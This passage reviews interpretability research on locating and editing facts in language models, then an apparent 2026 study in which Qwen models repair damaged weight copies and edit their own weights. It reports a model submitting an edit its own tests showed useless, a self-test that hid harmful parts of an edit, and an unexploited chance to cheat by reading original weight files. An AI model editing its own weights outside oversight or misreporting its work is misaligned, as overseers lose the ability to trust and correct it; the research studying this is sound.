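*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with edit success for each fact separately, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. It used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds the right place to edit, an edit at a given layer should work best on the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

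These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, another model and other editing methods. They also tried tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it, but even in the best case, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

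They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Similarly, a line at the top of the shop's prompt can override an old document further down. Restoring activations shows where the model carries the information when it answers normally, but an editor needs to know where a change would have the most effect. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that important activations in one part of the model don't show that its own weights produce the ability.

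A successful edit is also weak evidence that the researchers found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this on attention heads, small units within the attention part of each layer, by looking for edits that would make a model more truthful. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five each worked as well when edited alone as a set of 16 heads edited together, though none of the five predicted truthfulness well. The success of an edit to one head therefore couldn't show that truthfulness was located there.

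Tracing does predict the best place to edit in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with editing success across the layers of two models that don't write strictly from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of model they have, so it may be better to try a small edit and measure the result. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that the response to a weak intervention predicted the effects of stronger ones well, and that information about location added little to the prediction.

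### Giving a model its own weights

In these experiments, researchers decided what to edit. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, left that decision to the model. They used four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B to 27B). In each session, the model had to improve a set of weights at solving mathematics problems, without any training. It could take one of three actions at a time:

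- write Python code that reads or replaces weights
- have the weights answer practice problems, with its current edit, without it, or both
- read the activations that the weights produce on texts of its choice

A session allowed 200 runs of code and 20 requests to run the weights. One request could cover hundreds of answers, so the model could do a lot of trial and error. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, which ordinary training uses.

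Each session began with what Fan and colleagues call a starting diagnosis, though in the terms used here it is noticing rather than diagnosing. The weights were run on up to 256 practice problems, and the model was then told how many answers were right, how many had run out of tokens, and how many of those had ended in repetition.

The model could check an edit with a paired test, in which the edited and unedited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds:

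change = average over problems of (share right with the edit − share right without it)

The test also gives the uncertainty of this figure and the number of answers that changed from wrong to right or right to wrong. It is a counterfactual test with a control, although answers can differ slightly between runs even with the same weights and seeds.

### A block of noise in layer 30

For the repair experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model by replacing eight neighbouring rows of one MLP matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random numbers 200 times as large as the matrix's usual weights. The model doing the repair ran on its own undamaged weights and was told only that some values in a copy of them were corrupt. The damaged copy could not have repaired itself, since it failed all 64 problems in the starting diagnosis.

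The copy's activations grew sharply from layer to layer, so the model first edited the earliest layers, where the fault seemed likely to be. Those edits failed. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in each of the MLP matrices and many of the attention matrices. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 times the median in the others.

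After finding the damaged matrix, the model first limited the weights in layers 0 and 30 to five times the median, but more answers ran out of tokens. It then tried a limit of 15 times the median. Because it had wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread, it applied this limit to 19 healthy matrices in layers 0 to 10 as well as the damaged one. The edit worked in its tests, and it submitted it.

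Fan and colleagues evaluated the repair on 200 new problems, and also tested its two parts separately.

| Weights | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Full repair | 33.0% |
| Change to the damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| Changes to the 19 other matrices only | 0.5% |

The full repair recovered about 56% of the lost accuracy. It also worked on tasks with images, although the model had tested it only on text. On six sets of image problems, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original model.

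### Diagnosis or search?

The last two rows of the table are good evidence that the model identified the cause. Changing the matrix it had named repaired the copy almost completely, while applying the same rule to other matrices repaired nothing. The second test served as a control, but it changed fewer weights because few weights in a healthy matrix exceed the limit. The model located the fault by measuring the weights, then found the right strength for the repair by trial and error.

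But the diagnosis was only partly right. The model found the damaged matrix but not the eight damaged rows within it, and it wrongly identified 19 healthy matrices as faulty. Changing those lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model's tests compared the whole edit with the damaged copy, so they showed a large improvement and didn't reveal that most of the edit was harmful. The model could have discovered this by testing the parts separately, as Fan and colleagues did afterwards.

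The repair also didn't restore the original weights. The new values in the damaged rows are still noise, unrelated to the originals, but the rows are about ten times their original size, down from more than 200 times. Fan and colleagues had earlier found that noise 20 times the usual size did no measurable harm, which explains why shrinking the noise was enough. Setting the eight rows to zero would have brought them closer to the originals than the model's repair did, and might have worked just as well, but nobody tested this.

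The fault was also unusually easy to find. Fan and colleagues chose noise at 200 times the usual size because 20 and 60 times did little damage. At 20 times, the largest weight would have been about 140 times the median, within the range of the healthy matrices. Noise large enough to break the model was therefore large enough to show up in a simple scan. An engineer who suspected corrupt weights could write such a scan in a few lines, and it would have been a useful baseline for judging how hard the task was.

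The model could also have cheated by opening the files that held the original weights, because nothing blocked access to them. Fan and colleagues checked all the code from the repair sessions and found no attempt to open these files.

### What the smaller models did

The smaller models received copies of themselves with the same kind of damage, and none of those copies solved any of the 200 problems after the session. Almost all of the 2B model's code failed, and it submitted no edit. The 4B model treated a numerical error in its own calculations as a fault in the copy. It identified layer 21 as damaged, when the damage was in layer 15, and added more noise to many layers.

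The 9B model's code printed the spread of the weights in each MLP matrix, and the spread for the damaged matrix was about eight times as large as any other. The model didn't comment on this and changed unrelated parameters. None of its 17 paired tests produced a correct answer, with or without its edit, but it submitted an edit anyway.

Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to repair themselves "emerges with scale". But each model size had only one repair session, and the 9B model came close enough that it might have succeeded in another. The 27B model's repair works on new problems (p < 10⁻¹⁹), but that result doesn't measure how often the model would find such a repair if it started again.

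### Editing undamaged weights

The 27B model also edited its own undamaged weights, which is closer to correcting an ordinary fault. Many of its answers ran out of tokens before they were finished, but nearly all the finished ones were right, so the model looked for what kept it from stopping.

In its first session, the model withdrew its edit. In its second, it compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers. The activations differed most in the late layers, so the model edited those first, but these edits mostly made its answers worse. A small edit to layer 8, where the difference was much smaller, helped. As with facts, the best place to change a behaviour was not where it was easiest to see. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, the layer 8 edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%.

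Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with an added safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it on practice problems the model couldn't use during the session, and the model could withdraw the edit after seeing the result. The model submitted edits in three sessions.

| Session | Edit | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing parameter by 3.0 in 7 layers | +0.5 points (not significant) |
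| 2 | Reversed and strengthened one direction in layer 63 | +4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the timing parameter by 0.5 in 48 layers | +6.6 points |

These gains are convincing because Fan and colleagues chose the test in advance and used problems that had not appeared in any session. With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, which suggests that much of the gain came from finishing more answers.

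Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Accuracy rose steadily because the better edits happened to come later, which makes it misleading to say that the model "keeps getting better" over the sessions. If session 8 had run first, replacing its edit with the next one submitted would have lowered accuracy.

It is also unclear whether any of these edits corrected a cause. The model's generated explanation was that raising the timing parameter makes the layers' memory fade faster, so its reasoning gets stuck less, but no experiment tested this. Edits to layer 8, to layer 63 and to 48 layers at once all helped with the same problem, and they can't all have removed its only cause. They may have overridden the problem from different places, as edits to different layers can override a fact.

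Unlike the repair, the experiment has no control such as an equally large edit in a random direction. The model's many failed edits show that not just any change would help, but also how much it relied on search. The 27B model completed 12 sessions on its own weights, including two under an earlier version of the safeguard. It submitted four edits, and three significantly improved its accuracy.

### Faults without a damaged part

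Fan and colleagues planted a fault as well as studying natural ones because a model's failure to correct a natural fault has two possible explanations. The model may have edited badly, or there may be no edit that works. A planted fault rules out the second explanation, because restoring the original values would always fix it. It also lets researchers check the diagnosis against the known cause, as Min and colleagues did with flipped preference labels.

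But planting a fault this way makes the diagnosis much easier. The damaged rows were abnormal, so a scan could find them without running the model or looking at its answers. The weights that make the shop's chatbot say 30 days would not stand out like this, because training set them in the same way as every other weight, and they correctly record what the old web pages said. Many of them probably also help the model answer other questions, so limiting or deleting them could do more harm than good.

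A harder test would use a fault that leaves the weights looking normal. Researchers could shuffle the values within a matrix, which would leave its largest weight and median unchanged. They would have to shuffle many more than eight rows to break the model, though. They could also fine-tune the model on a false fact. The model would then have to find the fault from its effects on the answers.

Two other studies suggest how difficult this might be. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) looked for directions in the activations of software agents that predicted their behaviour, and then changed the activations along those directions. Early layers were enough to predict the behaviour, but the intervention changed it only at later layers. In a Qwen model, for example, intervening had no effect at layers 12 and 20, and reversed the behaviour 23% of the time at layer 24. In some other models, intervening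 at certain layers worked in most or all cases, so an intervention can work on ordinary failures if it is made at the right layer.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied a model with half a billion parameters that lost accuracy when it had to combine skills. Hiding one part of the input from another raised accuracy by 44.2 points when the researchers did it in every layer, and by 39.4 points when they did it only in the first third of the layers. They note that this shows where the intervention works, and that finding where the loss originates would take further evidence.
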